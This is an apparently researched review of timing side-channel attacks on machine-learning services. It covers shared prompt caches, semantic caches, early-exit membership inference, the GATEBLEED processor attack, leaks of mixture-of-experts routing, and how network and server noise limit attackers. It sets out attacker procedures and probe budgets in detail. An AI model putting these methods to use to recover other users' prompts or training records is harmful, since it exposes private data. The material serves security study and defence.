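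The researchers then imposed limits like those of a commercial service: 5,000 requests per minute, five minutes in total and a cache of 250,000 tokens. The best method for diseases recovered the exact entry in 62 per cent of cases, with 2,247 attempts on average, although its average time of 348 seconds exceeded the five-minute limit. Random guesses from the same collection of conversations reached 45.5 per cent, so common diseases probably account for much of the success. The best method for whole forms recovered only 12.5 per cent of them, with 1,086 attempts on average. Without the limits, the share rose to 49 per cent and the average number of attempts to about 503,000.

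Addagada considers a prompt that asks a bank's assistant for an account's transactions. At 5,000 requests per minute, trying all 100 million eight-digit account numbers would take two weeks, far longer than most caches keep an entry. If the attacker knows the first four digits, trying the rest takes two minutes. Checking whether someone has recently asked about one particular account is easier still, because it takes a single guess, whatever the block size. The need for good guesses therefore protects free text well, but gives little protection to short fields or to facts that an attacker already suspects.

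### Caches that match by meaning

A semantic cache stores answers and reuses them for questions with a similar meaning. It turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of earlier questions. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the system returns the stored answer without running the language model. A match takes milliseconds instead of seconds, so an attacker can easily recognise it even over a slow connection. The attacker doesn't need to guess the victim's exact words, but learns only that someone asked something similar.

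Song and colleagues attacked GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, with its default threshold. The attacker wanted to know whether a named person had a particular medical condition, and prepared probe questions that linked the two. The victim phrased the same question in varying ways. The attacker detected 81.4 per cent of the victim's questions with one probe and 95.4 per cent with five different probes. Before each new round, the attacker sent about 1,000 unrelated requests to clear old entries from the cache.

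With five probes, the attack also gave a false alarm for 15.2 per cent of questions about the same person and a different condition. These false alarms matter if the attacker has only a vague suspicion. If one in ten of Alice's medical questions were about heart disease, a match for "Alice" and "heart disease" would be right only about 41 per cent of the time, because the other nine questions would produce more false alarms than the tenth would produce correct matches.

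Zheng and colleagues also attacked GPTCache, with a stricter threshold and questions from 13 areas of law. They found a question similar enough to the victim's 43 per cent of the time for infringement and every time for traffic accidents. They do not report how many probes this took. Song and colleagues object that Zheng's attack cannot prevent matches with the attacker's own earlier probes, which would make it less reliable in practice.

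### How long an entry lasts and where it is

The attacker has to act while the victim's entry is still in the cache. Keys and values take up a lot of memory, roughly a megabyte per token according to Wu and colleagues, so servers discard the least recently used ones when memory runs out. Zheng and colleagues listed the cache lifetimes providers gave in 2024: five minutes for Anthropic, five to ten minutes for OpenAI, an hour by default for Google, and hours to days for DeepSeek.

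Short cache lifetimes don't protect all text equally. A popular application's system prompt stays in the cache because every user sends it again, while a private message may never be sent again. As an attacker works on such a message, each guess refreshes the part already recovered, but the rest keeps aging and may drop out of the cache.

In Wu and colleagues' test, the attack recovered less text once there were more than 200 users, because the users' requests filled the memory. At the rate they assumed, 200 users send less than one request per second. A large public service handles far more traffic, though it also has far more memory. Heavy traffic also makes the timing signal less reliable. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) found that two background clients reduced the difference between hits and misses, relative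 to random variation, from 0.78 to 0.21.

A large service also runs many machines, and a correct guess may reach one that does not hold the victim's prompt. Song and colleagues argue that this is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because some serving systems send requests with the same opening to the same machine. This routing makes the cache more useful for all users, and it also makes an attacker's correct guess more likely to reach the machine that holds the victim's prompt.

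### Which providers shared caches between customers

None of these attacks works across customers if each customer has a separate cache. Song and colleagues timed repeated identical requests to 11 commercial services in August 2024 and found signs of prefix caching in seven. But a customer who repeats a request may be hitting a cache entry from their own earlier request, so the test does not show that different customers shared a cache.

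In September and October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues tested whether language model APIs share cached prompts between accounts (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. A second account, in a different organisation where the provider supported organisations, then sent a prompt with the same first 95 per cent. The researchers compared 250 response times for these matching prompts with 250 for completely new prompts. They reported caching only if a difference in response times as large as the one they observed would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

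They found caching at eight of 17 providers, and seven of the eight shared a cache among all customers for at least one model.

| Scope of the cache | Providers and models |
|---|---|
| All customers | Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, Perplexity and Replicate (Llama 3 or 3.1 8B); OpenAI and Microsoft Azure (an embedding model) |
| One organisation | Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku); OpenAI (GPT-4o mini) |

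The audit is strong evidence that the caches were shared, but it does not show that an attacker could have read anyone's prompts. It used long prompts that the researchers already knew. When they shortened the prompts or the matching openings far enough, they could no longer tell cache hits from misses. They could not reliably detect one additional matching token, and they could not carry out a practical attack to extract prompts. The attacks that recovered text token by token ran on servers that the researchers controlled.

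Gu and colleagues reported their results to the providers, and at least five made changes. OpenAI stopped sharing its embedding model's cache before the paper appeared.

### Cache scope in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stated in 2024 that their chat models' caches were separate for each organisation, and the audit's results were consistent with this. According to *Where the Savings Go* (2026), Anthropic's documentation now has a section on cache storage and sharing, and OpenAI's has one on the location of its cache. The 2024 results are too old to establish how the smaller providers' caches work today. A customer could repeat the audit, which cost less than nine dollars per test on a chat model.

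Companies that run open-source software have to decide for themselves whether their customers share a cache. Addagada reports that vLLM and SGLang identify stored text by its tokens alone, so by default all customers of a server share one cache. vLLM can optionally mix a secret value into the first hash, which prevents matches between customers who have different values. vLLM's default of 16-token blocks also makes free text very hard to recover, as the calculation above shows.

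Even when a provider separates its customers' caches, people who use the same customer's application may share one. Song and colleagues built an application that summarises documents with DeepSeek's commercial service. DeepSeek keeps a separate cache for each customer, but the application sent all its users' documents through one developer account. An attacker who used the application checked for 200 known documents, each about 12,000 to 24,000 tokens long, and treated any reply that began within two seconds as a sign that someone had already uploaded the document. The attack was 89 per cent accurate, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. A law firm's rivals could learn something important just by finding out that someone had uploaded a particular contract. Gu and colleagues had found no timing difference at DeepSeek, perhaps because their prompts were much shorter.

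Relays cause the same problem on a larger scale. A relay is a company that gives its customers access to several model providers and pays the providers' bills. *KeyPooling* (2026) notes that a provider may treat all of a relay's customers as a single customer, so separate accounts at the relay do not guarantee separate caches. The researchers observed cache reuse between customers in five relay configurations that they had deliberately set up to pool customers, so the result shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is. Some providers also report how many tokens of a prompt came from the cache. If a relay that pools its customers passes this number on, an attacker can learn the length of the match without timing anything.

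## What timing reveals about training data and routing inside a model

Timing can also allow membership inference, which can expose people whose records helped train a model, even if they have never used it. If a hospital trains a model on its patients' files, someone who learns that a person's file was in the training data also learns that the person was a patient there.

The attacker already has a copy of the record, sends it to the model and studies the response. Many attacks use the model's confidence, because models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on than about new ones. A provider can hide the confidence scores by returning only the predicted label, but in an early-exit network, confidence also determines where an input exits. Training records are more likely to exit early, so a fast reply is evidence that the record was in the training data, even when the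 scores are hidden.

### How much the exit adds to an ordinary attack

Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Auditing Membership Leakages of Multi-Exit Networks*, tested this on three collections of photographs and on records of purchases, visited places and hospital stays. They split each dataset into four equal parts, using one to train the target network and another to supply non-members. The other two did the same for a shadow model, the attacker's imitation of the target. The attacker knows which records trained the shadow model, and can use it to learn how responses to members and non-members differ. Half of the test records were members, so random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

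Early-exit networks leaked less about their training data than ordinary ones to begin with. An attack based on confidence scores was right 87.4 per cent of the time on an ordinary VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR100, but averaged only 59.1 per cent on versions with two to six exits. Li and colleagues explain that the part of the network before an early exit has less capacity to memorise its training data. Members and non-members of the training set were hard to tell apart at the first exits and easier at the later ones.

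Knowing which exit a record took helps an attacker infer whether it was in the training data, because members exited early more often than non-members. It also helps the attacker interpret other evidence. In one attack that uses only predicted labels, the attacker alters a record until its label changes, and treats the record as a member if this takes a large alteration. An attacker who knows the exits can set a different cut-off for the size of the alteration at each exit.

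Li and colleagues inferred each record's exit by timing the record ten times, averaging the results and using kernel density estimation to sort the averages into clusters, one for each exit. This identified the correct exit at least 99.96 per cent of the time when each graphics processor ran one network. When each ran four, average accuracy ranged from 71 to 99.7 per cent, depending on the network and dataset.

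For a WideResNet trained on CIFAR100, knowing the exits raised the attack's accuracy from 68.0 to 76.8 per cent. The attacker in that test saw the exits directly, but attackers who inferred them from timing did about as well when each network had its own processor. In another test, where the shadow model had a different design from the target, knowing the exits raised accuracy from 72.1 to 79.4 per cent. These gains are useful, but typical gains may be smaller because Li and colleagues picked out these examples. Their attacks also used the model's scores or labels, so the results do not show what timing alone could reveal.

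### A processor that powers down when idle

*GATEBLEED* needs neither scores nor labels. Recent Intel server processors have a unit in each core, called Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), that multiplies matrices quickly. The unit saves power by switching off in stages when idle, so the next multiplication is delayed while it powers back up. A multiplication takes about 50 processor cycles when the unit is fully on. As the idle period lengthens, this rises in steps to 600, 6,000, 9,000 and finally 20,000 cycles, or about 10 microseconds.

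The researchers checked other possible causes, such as changes in the processor's speed, the values in the matrices and the sleep states of the whole core. None explained the five stages. The processor's power consumption also fell in steps, from 142.1 to 138.5 watts, as the unit stayed idle longer. Intel confirmed the findings.

The attack on training data works as follows.

1. The attacker sends a record to a model that runs on the same processor core as the attacker's own program.
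2. The operating system switches the core back and forth between the model and the attacker's program.
3. At each turn, the attacker's program times one small matrix multiplication of its own.
4. A fast multiplication means that the model used AMX recently, and a slow one means that it did not.

AMX stays powered on while the model runs all its layers, so every multiplication is fast, but if the record exits halfway, AMX powers down and later multiplications are slow. The attacker's own multiplications also power on the unit, so the attacker presumably has to space them far enough apart for it to power down again.

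An attacker who times their own matrix multiplication can detect an early exit even when every reply takes the same time. Suppose a provider fills the time after an early exit with dummy instructions, so that every query takes 10 milliseconds. Reply times then don't reveal the exit. But the dummy instructions don't multiply matrices, so AMX still powers down and the attacker's next multiplication is slow.

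*GATEBLEED* tested this on a six-layer network that recognises handwritten digits and can exit after its second layer. The two paths were made to take essentially the same time. Over 20,000 trials, the attack identified the path correctly 99.72 per cent of the time and mistook a full run for an early exit 0.54 per cent of the time. It was less reliable when the early exit skipped fewer layers. With two layers skipped, it could tell which was which about 85 per cent of the time when given one random early exit and one random full run.

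### From the exit to membership

For the membership test, the team built a 24-layer transformer that could exit after layer 12 and trained it on 784 English sentences. The attack was right 81 per cent of the time, recognising 78 per cent of members and wrongly flagging 16 per cent of non-members.

The attack identified the exit in a transformer of this kind 100 per cent of the time, so imprecise timing probably caused few of the errors. Most must come from the second step, inferring from the exit whether a sentence was in the training data, because some new sentences are easy enough to exit early and some training sentences are too hard to do so.

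The false positives matter more when members are rare. Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 records, of which 100 were in the training data. At the reported rates, the attack would flag 78 members and 144 non-members, so only 35 per cent of the flagged records would be members. That is well above the 10 per cent expected by chance, but far too low for a flag to prove that a company trained on someone's medical file.

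Larger models may also behave differently. In a 2026 article on *GATEBLEED*, the researchers call the 81 per cent an upper bound for their set-up. A results table in the article lists the model at a billion parameters, but the published dimensions imply only about ten million, excluding its vocabulary. A model trained on 784 sentences can easily memorise them, which should make them unusually easy to recognise as members. The article also reports 99 per cent accuracy for membership on the digit network, but the detailed results in the 2025 paper list only the recovery of exits for that network, so the 99 per cent may refer to exits.

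The attacker needs to share a core with the model and be able to query it, but does not need administrator rights or shared memory. In the 2025 paper, the transformer's total response time also differed between members and non-members by about 500,000 cycles, or a quarter of a millisecond. A remote attacker might be able to measure this difference, but the reported accuracy comes from an attacker on the same core.

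### When training pictures take longer

An object detector can respond more slowly when its confidence is high. It discards low-confidence boxes before the final step, non-maximum suppression, so higher confidence in an object leaves more boxes to compare. Detectors tend to be more confident on images from their training data, so these images tend to take longer to process, whereas in an early-exit network they tend to take less time.

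*The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference* describes how an outsider can estimate the time a detector spends on its final step, non-maximum suppression. The attacker first sends all-black pictures of different sizes, in which the detector finds nothing, to learn how long the neural network takes for each size. The attacker then subtracts this time from the total for a real picture of the same size.

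The attacker can also magnify the differences by combining many copies of a picture into one large picture. The number of comparisons is roughly the number of objects times the number of boxes. A five-by-five grid multiplies both by 25, so it can increase the comparisons about 625-fold.

The researchers used this for dataset inference, which means testing whether a whole set of pictures was in the training data. They trained the YOLOv3 detector on 2,000 pictures of people and compared these with 2,000 pictures it had not seen. After the five-by-five enlargement, the final step took at least 75 seconds for 6.8 per cent of the training pictures and 2.9 per cent of the others. To test a new set, the attacker measures what share of its pictures take that long and checks which of the two rates is closer.

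An attacker learns very little from timing one picture, because more than nine in ten pictures, whether from the training set or new, finish in under 75 seconds. Timing a set of pictures that are all of one kind gives better evidence. If the pictures are independent and the two rates are exact, an attacker with 100 pictures would expect about seven to take 75 seconds or more if they came from the training set, and about three if they were new. The attacker would misidentify the set roughly one time in six. With 1,000 pictures, the expected numbers rise to 68 and 29, and the attacker would be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time.

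Real sets may be less informative, because pictures of one person or from one camera are not independent. The researchers chose the 75-second limit after looking at the same timings, which probably makes the difference look somewhat larger than it would on new pictures. They calculated a limit on the attack's false-positive rate rather than running the attack repeatedly on different sets. The attacker also needs some pictures known to be in the training data and some known not to be, or a shadow model in their place.

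The same signal can help an attacker hide an object from the detector. The attacker makes 20 slightly altered versions of a picture, times the detector on each, and changes the picture to be more like the versions that ran faster, because a faster run suggests lower confidence. In a test on 280 pictures, this attack hid objects with smaller changes than a similar attack that used only the detector's output.

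### What the choice of experts reveals

In a mixture-of-experts model, the gate chooses experts according to a token's meaning and context, so the choices contain information about the text. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) measured how much in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, using gpt-oss-20b, which selects four of 32 experts in each of 24 layers. With 35,960 possible combinations per layer, the choice in one layer can carry up to 15.1 bits, and the choices in all 24 layers up to 363. The gate uses some combinations far more than others, which lowers the limit to about 206 bits. By comparison, identifying one token from the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes at most 17.6 bits.

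Nuriyev and Kulp tested how well an attacker could identify tokens from a record of the experts chosen for them in all 24 layers of a model. A small neural network that saw the choices for one token identified it 63.1 per cent of the time. A transformer that saw the choices for 32 tokens in a row identified 91.2 per cent of the tokens. Because the attacker was given this record, the results do not show whether anyone could observe the choices.

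Coarser information can be enough to identify an input's subject. In *CipherGenome* (2026), a system for analysing DNA sequences with a mixture-of-experts model, a classifier was given only the number of tokens sent to each expert. It identified which of 16 groups of organisms a sequence came from 54.9 per cent of the time, compared with 6.25 per cent for guessing. This test did not involve timing either.

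*MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of trace. A model processes all the tokens in a prompt together, so an observer can learn how many tokens each expert handled but not which ones. The model then writes its reply one token at a time, which lets the observer learn which experts each token used.

Researchers tried to identify which of 116 illnesses a synthetic medical prompt mentioned, using the number of tokens routed to each expert in DeepSeek-V2 Lite, which has 64 experts per layer. With direct access to these counts, they were right 99.9 per cent of the time for short prompts that followed a known template and 56.5 per cent of the time for short free text, compared with 0.9 per cent expected from guessing. Templated prompts differ in little except the patient's details, so the illness has a clear effect on the counts. For a model with only four experts per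 layer, accuracy was lower, at 47.3 per cent for templates and 9.5 per cent for free text.

Ding and colleagues used the experts selected for each output token to recover more than 90 per cent of the tokens in replies. The errors in their examples were often in specific details, such as "Sixhour Hotel" for "Four Seasons Hotel" and 1989 for 1999. Accuracy depended on the attacker having similar text for training. It was 93.6 per cent on one general collection of replies, but fell to 67.8 per cent when the attacker had trained only on medical text.

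Routing choices also reveal information about images. In 25 per cent of cases, Ding and colleagues identified which of 300 celebrities appeared in a photograph given to a model that accepts images. They again had direct access to the number of tokens sent to each expert.

### Which attacks observe routing by time

Ding and colleagues then tried to recover the traces without direct access. Three of their four methods time the attacker's own operations on shared hardware instead of the victim's reply.

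| Hardware | What the attacker measures | What it reveals | How well it matches the true trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor | Time to load the attacker's own data and instructions into a shared cache | Tokens per expert | Correlation of 0.90 |
| Ordinary processor | Time to reload a piece of each expert into memory | Experts used for each output token | 99.2% of experts correct |
| Graphics processor | Number of parallel threads, read from a performance counter | Tokens per expert | Correlation of 0.99 |
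| Graphics processor | Time to read a piece of each expert from memory | Experts used for each output token | 94.3% of experts correct |

The first method works because an ordinary processor runs the experts one after another, and an expert with more tokens takes longer. The attacker's program keeps loading its own data and instructions into the cache, a small fast memory that it shares with the model. Loading slows when the model uses more of the cache, and the pattern of slowdowns shows where each expert starts and ends.

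In the second method, the attacker asks the operating system to move one piece of every expert out of main memory. When the model then produces a token, it brings the experts it uses back in. The attacker reloads all the pieces, and the ones that load quickly belong to the experts the model used. The attacker has to repeat this for every token, in step with the model.

With these methods, Ding and colleagues identified the illness in short templated prompts 99.8 per cent of the time on both kinds of hardware. They recovered 92.8 per cent of reply tokens on the ordinary processor and 82.5 per cent on the graphics processor. On the ordinary processor, the attacker has to share a core with the model. The methods that identify the experts for each output token also need shared access to the experts in memory, and they became less accurate while other users were running the same model.

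The *GATEBLEED* attack can also detect routing, but only when the experts differ in how long they use AMX. The team built a test model with two experts, one with 24 layers and the other with between 10 and 22. The attack always identified the expert when the difference was at least eight layers. With a difference of five layers it was right 90 per cent of the time, and with two layers 46 per cent, no better than guessing. The experts in Mixtral and many other widely used models are all the same size, so this result provides little evidence about routing in those models.

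None of these experiments recovered the choice of experts from the timing of replies over a network. That would be much harder, because experts of equal size do the same amount of work for each token, and a reply's timing combines the effects of many layers and often of other users' tokens in the same batch.

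## How measurement noise limits the observer

An observer never sees the running time of an execution path by itself. What they measure is

observed time = path time + noise

The noise comes from network transit, queueing behind other requests, the other inputs in a shared batch, and changes in hardware speed. The observer can subtract a constant delay, so only variation in the delay obscures the path an input takes through the model. If every network round trip took exactly 13 milliseconds, a distant server would be as easy to time as one in the next room.

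*Isonomy* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) divides a language model's time to first token into gateway time (which includes the network), queueing time and execution time. The server processes parts of several requests together in each step, so other users' requests affect the execution time as well as the queue. Gateway time is usually much shorter than the time spent in steps, so for a language model the server probably adds more noise than the network, and moving closer to the server would help the observer only a little.

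### Effect size and AUROC

Whether noise hides a gap depends on the size of the gap relative to the noise. The effect size, d, expresses this as a ratio:

d = (mean of the slower group − mean of the faster group) / standard deviation within a group

The standard deviation measures how far individual times typically lie from their group's mean. A gap of 2 milliseconds gives d = 2 if the standard deviation is 1 millisecond, and d = 0.2 if it is 10.

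AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen time from the slower group is longer than one from the faster group. It is 0.5 if timing reveals nothing and 1 if the groups never overlap. Unlike accuracy, it does not depend on where the observer puts the cut-off between "fast" and "slow".

If the times in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, d determines the other two measures. AUROC is Φ(d/√2), and an observer who puts the cut-off halfway between the means is right with probability Φ(d/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

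### Averaging, and an example with 194 measurements

Averaging reduces noise because independent errors partly cancel. If each measurement has variance σ², the sum of n independent measurements has variance nσ², so their average has variance σ²/n and standard deviation σ/√n. Averaging four measurements halves the noise, and averaging a hundred reduces it to a tenth.

Suppose an attacker wants to tell apart two neighbouring exits of an image classifier. The smallest timing gap that Tian and colleagues measured on a graphics processor in 2026 was 0.26 milliseconds. Akinsanya and Brennan measured round trips over the internet with a standard deviation of 1.1 milliseconds. The gap is therefore about 0.24 standard deviations (d = 0.24), so one measurement identifies the exit correctly about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

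The attacker wants an error rate of 5 per cent for each exit. In a normal distribution, 5 per cent of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, and another 5 per cent lie as far below it. Each mean must therefore be 1.645 standard deviations of the average from the cut-off, and the gap must be twice that:

0.26 = 2 × 1.645 × 1.1/√n, so n = (3.29 × 1.1/0.26)² ≈ 194

The next table applies the same calculation to other effect sizes.

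| d | AUROC | One measurement right | Measurements for 5% error each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 54% | 271 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 60% | 44 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 69% | 11 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 84% | 3 |
| 3.3 | 0.99 | 95% | 1 |

The number of measurements an attacker needs grows with the square of the ratio of noise to gap, so doubling the noise or halving the gap quadruples it. When Tian and colleagues ran their networks in an enclave, the smallest gap was 1.04 milliseconds, and 13 measurements would be enough. *Prime+Probe 1, JavaScript 0* (2021) reports network jitter with a standard deviation of 0.17 milliseconds on a local network and 0.78 milliseconds to a cross-continent server. For the 0.26-millisecond gap, the attacker would therefore need five measurements on the local network and 98 to the cross-continent server.

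The figure of 194 assumes that the noise is normal, independent from one measurement to the next and equally large for both exits. It also assumes that the attacker knows both means exactly, that the means stay fixed, and that the server adds no noise of its own. On a shared service, most of these assumptions are optimistic.

More importantly, all 194 measurements have to be of the same input. An attacker can send their own picture 194 times to build a timing profile, but a victim usually sends a picture once. With 1.1 milliseconds of noise, a single reply gives an error rate of 5 per cent or less only if the gap is at least 3.6 milliseconds. Some gaps are that large, as in one of Tian and colleagues' networks, which took 0.67 milliseconds to reach its first exit and 4.40 to reach its last. An eavesdropper on a quiet connection could distinguish those two exits from one reply, but not neighbouring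 exits.

### When averaging works less well

Repeated timings are often not independent. *SILENT* (Dunsche, Erinola and colleagues, 2025), which presents a statistical test for timing leaks, explains that one measurement can change the contents of a cache or the processor's speed, which affects the next measurement. Heavy load on the server can also slow a whole series of requests.

Even weak correlation between measurements matters when there are many of them. If every pair has correlation ρ, then n measurements are worth only n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.05, the 194 measurements are worth about 18, and no number of measurements is worth more than 20. An attacker can cancel much of a shared delay by sending a control request next to each probe and comparing the two, as Song and colleagues did with deliberately wrong prompts, but each comparison then contains the independent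 noise of both requests.

Dependence between measurements can also make a leak appear where none exists. An earlier statistical tool reported a timing leak in the cryptographic library mbedTLS, but the researchers who ran it found no cause in the code. Dunsche and colleagues reanalysed the measurements and found strong positive correlation between them and no sign of a leak. They estimated that reliably detecting a difference of the reported size would have taken 13.4 million measurements. Someone who ignores dependence when building a timing profile could similarly trust a pattern that will not recur.

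Network delays aren't normally distributed either. They have a minimum, set by the distance and the equipment, but no clear maximum. If one reply in a hundred in the example arrives 50 milliseconds late, the standard deviation rises from 1.1 to 5.1 milliseconds, and an attacker who takes simple averages needs about 4,200 measurements instead of 194. Discarding the late replies brings the number back to roughly 194. Dunsche and colleagues compare quantiles, such as the time below which 10 per cent of replies fall, partly because this requires fewer assumptions about the shape of the noise.

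The researchers also tested how distance changes the number of measurements needed. Their web server checked whether a user name existed and computed a hash of the password only if it did, which took roughly 11 microseconds longer. Their test detected this difference with 1,500 measurements on the same machine, 1,200 over a local network and about 7,000 over a nearby internet connection. Between continents, 10,000 measurements were too noisy to estimate the size of the difference. Using the size from the local test instead, the researchers estimated that detection would take almost 400,000 measurements. The difference is more than 20 times smaller than the 0.26-millisecond gap between exits, so distance protects against this leak much better than against the exit leak.

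### A 700-mile connection

To test their attack over the internet, Akinsanya and Brennan put their classifiers on a Google Cloud server in South Carolina and timed them from a laboratory in New Jersey, about 700 miles away. Round trips took 13.1 milliseconds on average and ranged from 10.5 to 14.8. The researchers timed each picture ten times, removed outliers and averaged the rest, whereas on the local network they had averaged five timings.

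The table compares the attack's accuracy in the two settings, in per cent.

| Network and pictures | Best cluster, local | Best cluster, internet | All pictures, local | All pictures, internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlockDrop, CIFAR10 | 98.94 | 76.09 | 25.93 | 17.06 |
| SkipNet, CIFAR10 | 60.98 | 60.00 | 17.56 | 20.39 |
| RANet, skin moles | 95.05 | 86.49 | 72.26 | 68.75 |
| MSDNet, skin moles | 89.32 | 83.00 | 68.06 | 63.89 |
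| Branchy-AlexNet, skin moles | 82.61 | 84.88 | 70.37 | 68.24 |
| SDNet, face ages | 94.29 | 92.86 | 43.21 | 45.94 |
| Branchy-AlexNet, face ages | 78.26 | 71.43 | 45.71 | 35.51 |

The attack lost the most accuracy on BlockDrop. The best cluster held about 5 per cent of the pictures in both settings, but the attack's accuracy on it fell from 98.94 to 76.09 per cent. The second figure is consistent with 70 correct guesses out of 92, compared with 93 out of 94 on the local network, a fall too large to be chance. Most of the other changes are small, and some are in the opposite direction. Noise can't make SkipNet easier to attack, so the rise from 17.56 to 20.39 per cent on that model must have another cause, such as random variation in training the attack or the change of server.

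The timing gaps between RANet's exits were probably much larger than the noise. Relaxing its exit thresholds cut its running time on the mole test by 17.9 seconds. If that is the total for all 2,400 test pictures, the average reduction was 7.5 milliseconds per picture, and the difference between RANet's fastest and slowest paths must have been at least as large. That is nearly seven times the standard deviation of the round trips, so the connection could make RANet's exits only slightly harder to tell apart.

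As on the local network, averaging makes the results look better than an eavesdropper should expect. If the errors were independent, averaging ten timings reduced the noise from 1.1 to about 0.35 milliseconds. An eavesdropper gets only one timing of a victim's reply, with the full 1.1 milliseconds of noise, and can't replace it if it is an outlier. Akinsanya and Brennan do not report accuracy on single, unaveraged replies, and they chose only models that had leaked strongly on the local network. The experiment is good evidence that the timing gaps persist over a real internet connection, but weaker evidence about how often a guess from one reply would be right.

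### Busy servers

Other customers' requests can create much more noise than the network does. Abu Bakar studied this noise on a vLLM server that ran an 8-billion-parameter language model on one graphics processor while real users kept sending requests. Each test timed a prompt twice, first when its opening was not in the prefix cache and then when it was, and recorded whether the cached version was faster. To make the server busier, Abu Bakar added "workers", programs that continuously sent other requests.

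The main experiment had 12 runs at each load level. The last column below gives the chance that most of nine pairs point in the right direction, if the pairs are independent.

| Added workers | d | Cached prompt faster | Majority of nine right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 79.0% | 98% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 63.3% | 80% |
| 4 | 0.14 | 61.0% | 75% |
| 8 | 0.08 | 58.7% | 71% |

Two workers removed almost three-quarters of the effect. Abu Bakar detected no statistically significant further loss with more workers, though the average effect kept falling. With 12 runs per level, the experiment could easily have missed a modest decline between two workers and eight.

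The majority figures come from the binomial formula. If one pair is right with probability p, then

P(majority of nine right) = Σ C(9, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)⁹⁻ⁱ, for i from 5 to 9

where C(9, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the nine pairs are right. To do as well with two workers as with none, an attacker would need about 51 pairs instead of nine. The extra load therefore makes the attack five or six times as expensive without preventing it. A majority vote also ignores how large each time difference was, so a cleverer attacker would need fewer pairs.

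The calculation favours the attacker in one respect, because Abu Bakar knew which prompt was in the cache and could test a fresh pair whenever needed. A real attacker's first probe adds its own entry to the cache, so Sun and Xiao allow only one direct probe per prefix. They note that sending several probes almost simultaneously does not avoid the problem. Nine independent probes are realistic only for text that returns to the cache after the attacker clears it, such as a popular application's system prompt.

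Abu Bakar next varied how much of each probe's duration overlapped with an added request, in 120 runs of 50 pairs each. AUROC fell from 0.650 with no added requests to 0.531 at about 61 per cent overlap, then rose to 0.574 when the overlap was almost complete, so more load did not always weaken the signal. At an AUROC of 0.531, a majority vote over nine pairs would be right only 56 per cent of the time, and matching the 98 per cent in the table would take more than 1,500 pairs.

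Changes in load may explain this dip. If other requests come and go, the server may be busier for one probe in a pair than for the other, whereas a constantly busy server slows both. Signal strength (d) correlated more strongly with variation in the number of simultaneous requests (−0.42) than with the overlap itself (−0.11). This is only a correlation, because Abu Bakar could not see how the server scheduled its work.

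The runs at different load levels took place one after another over two and a half hours, so changes in the real users' traffic might have caused the dip. Abu Bakar therefore repeated three of the levels, alternating between them. The levels ranked in the same order as before, with d at 0.25 without added load, 0.03 at the middle level and 0.07 at the highest.

The main result also held on a different system, in which vLLM ran one model across two graphics processors in separate machines. Four workers reduced the effect size d from 3.42 to 0.51 there. Two small tests on SGLang were inconclusive. In both, d rose slightly under load, but the differences were well within chance. SGLang was also sharing its hardware with the live vLLM service, so the hardware was busy even in the quiet condition. The finding is therefore solid for vLLM on this type of processor, but it remains open for other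 systems.

Many published attacks ran on servers with little other traffic. *Mirage* describes processing one request at a time as the setting that favours the attacker, because it makes the signal clearer. Results from such tests can be correct and still underestimate how many probes an attacker would need on a busy server. Abu Bakar warns against treating load as a defence, since an attacker can wait until the server is quiet.

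### Drift

Averaging reduces random errors but doesn't correct for a change in the underlying times. In the example with 194 measurements, the cut-off lies 0.13 milliseconds from each mean. If an update slows every reply by 0.13 milliseconds after the attacker has built the profile, the mean for the faster exit moves to the cut-off, and the attacker misclassifies inputs that use that exit half the time, however many measurements they average.

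Carlini and Nasr tested how quickly a timing attack loses accuracy on commercial services by training their two-prompt attack on the first day and repeating it for a month without retraining. For Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, the attack stayed about as accurate as on the first day. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it worked well until near the end of the month, when its accuracy suddenly fell to the level of random guessing, probably because OpenAI changed how it served the model. For GPT-4 Turbo, accuracy declined gradually, which could reflect frequent small changes to the service or a shift in how heavily people used it.

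Drift can be faster than that. Without added workers, the effect size on Abu Bakar's server was 1.13 in the first experiment, 0.78 in the second and 0.30 in a later one. The set-up was the same, so the most likely reason is that real users' traffic changed. An attacker's profile could therefore become misleading within a day.

An attacker who is also a customer can correct for much of this noise by measuring the service's current speed with their own requests, as *Time Will Tell* does. The correction works best when a change affects all replies equally. If a provider replaces the model or turns on a different kind of speculative decoding, the timing pattern changes and the attacker has to build a new profile.

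### Batching

Batching adds noise, but it can also remove the signal. This would happen with mole pictures if the server held every reply until the whole batch was finished.

*Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX* (Liu, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) explains why early exits become rare when a language model processes requests in batches and a batch can exit only when every token is ready. If each token is ready to exit with probability p, all N tokens in a batch are ready together with probability pᴺ. For p = 0.9, that is 19 per cent of steps with 16 requests and 0.1 per cent with 64. In tests of a 13-billion-parameter model, about half of the tokens exited early when the server handled one request at a time. With batches of 64 requests under this rule, 0.5 per cent exited early on mathematics problems. An observer timing such a server would almost always measure the full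 running time, and repeating the measurement would not help, because the early exits that would shorten it hardly ever happen.

Under other rules, the time depends mainly on other users' text. If the batch exits whenever more than half of its tokens are ready, a single user's token rarely decides the outcome. However, this rule forces tokens out before the model is confident, and in the same test it reduced the share of mathematics problems answered correctly from 21.6 to 3.2 per cent.

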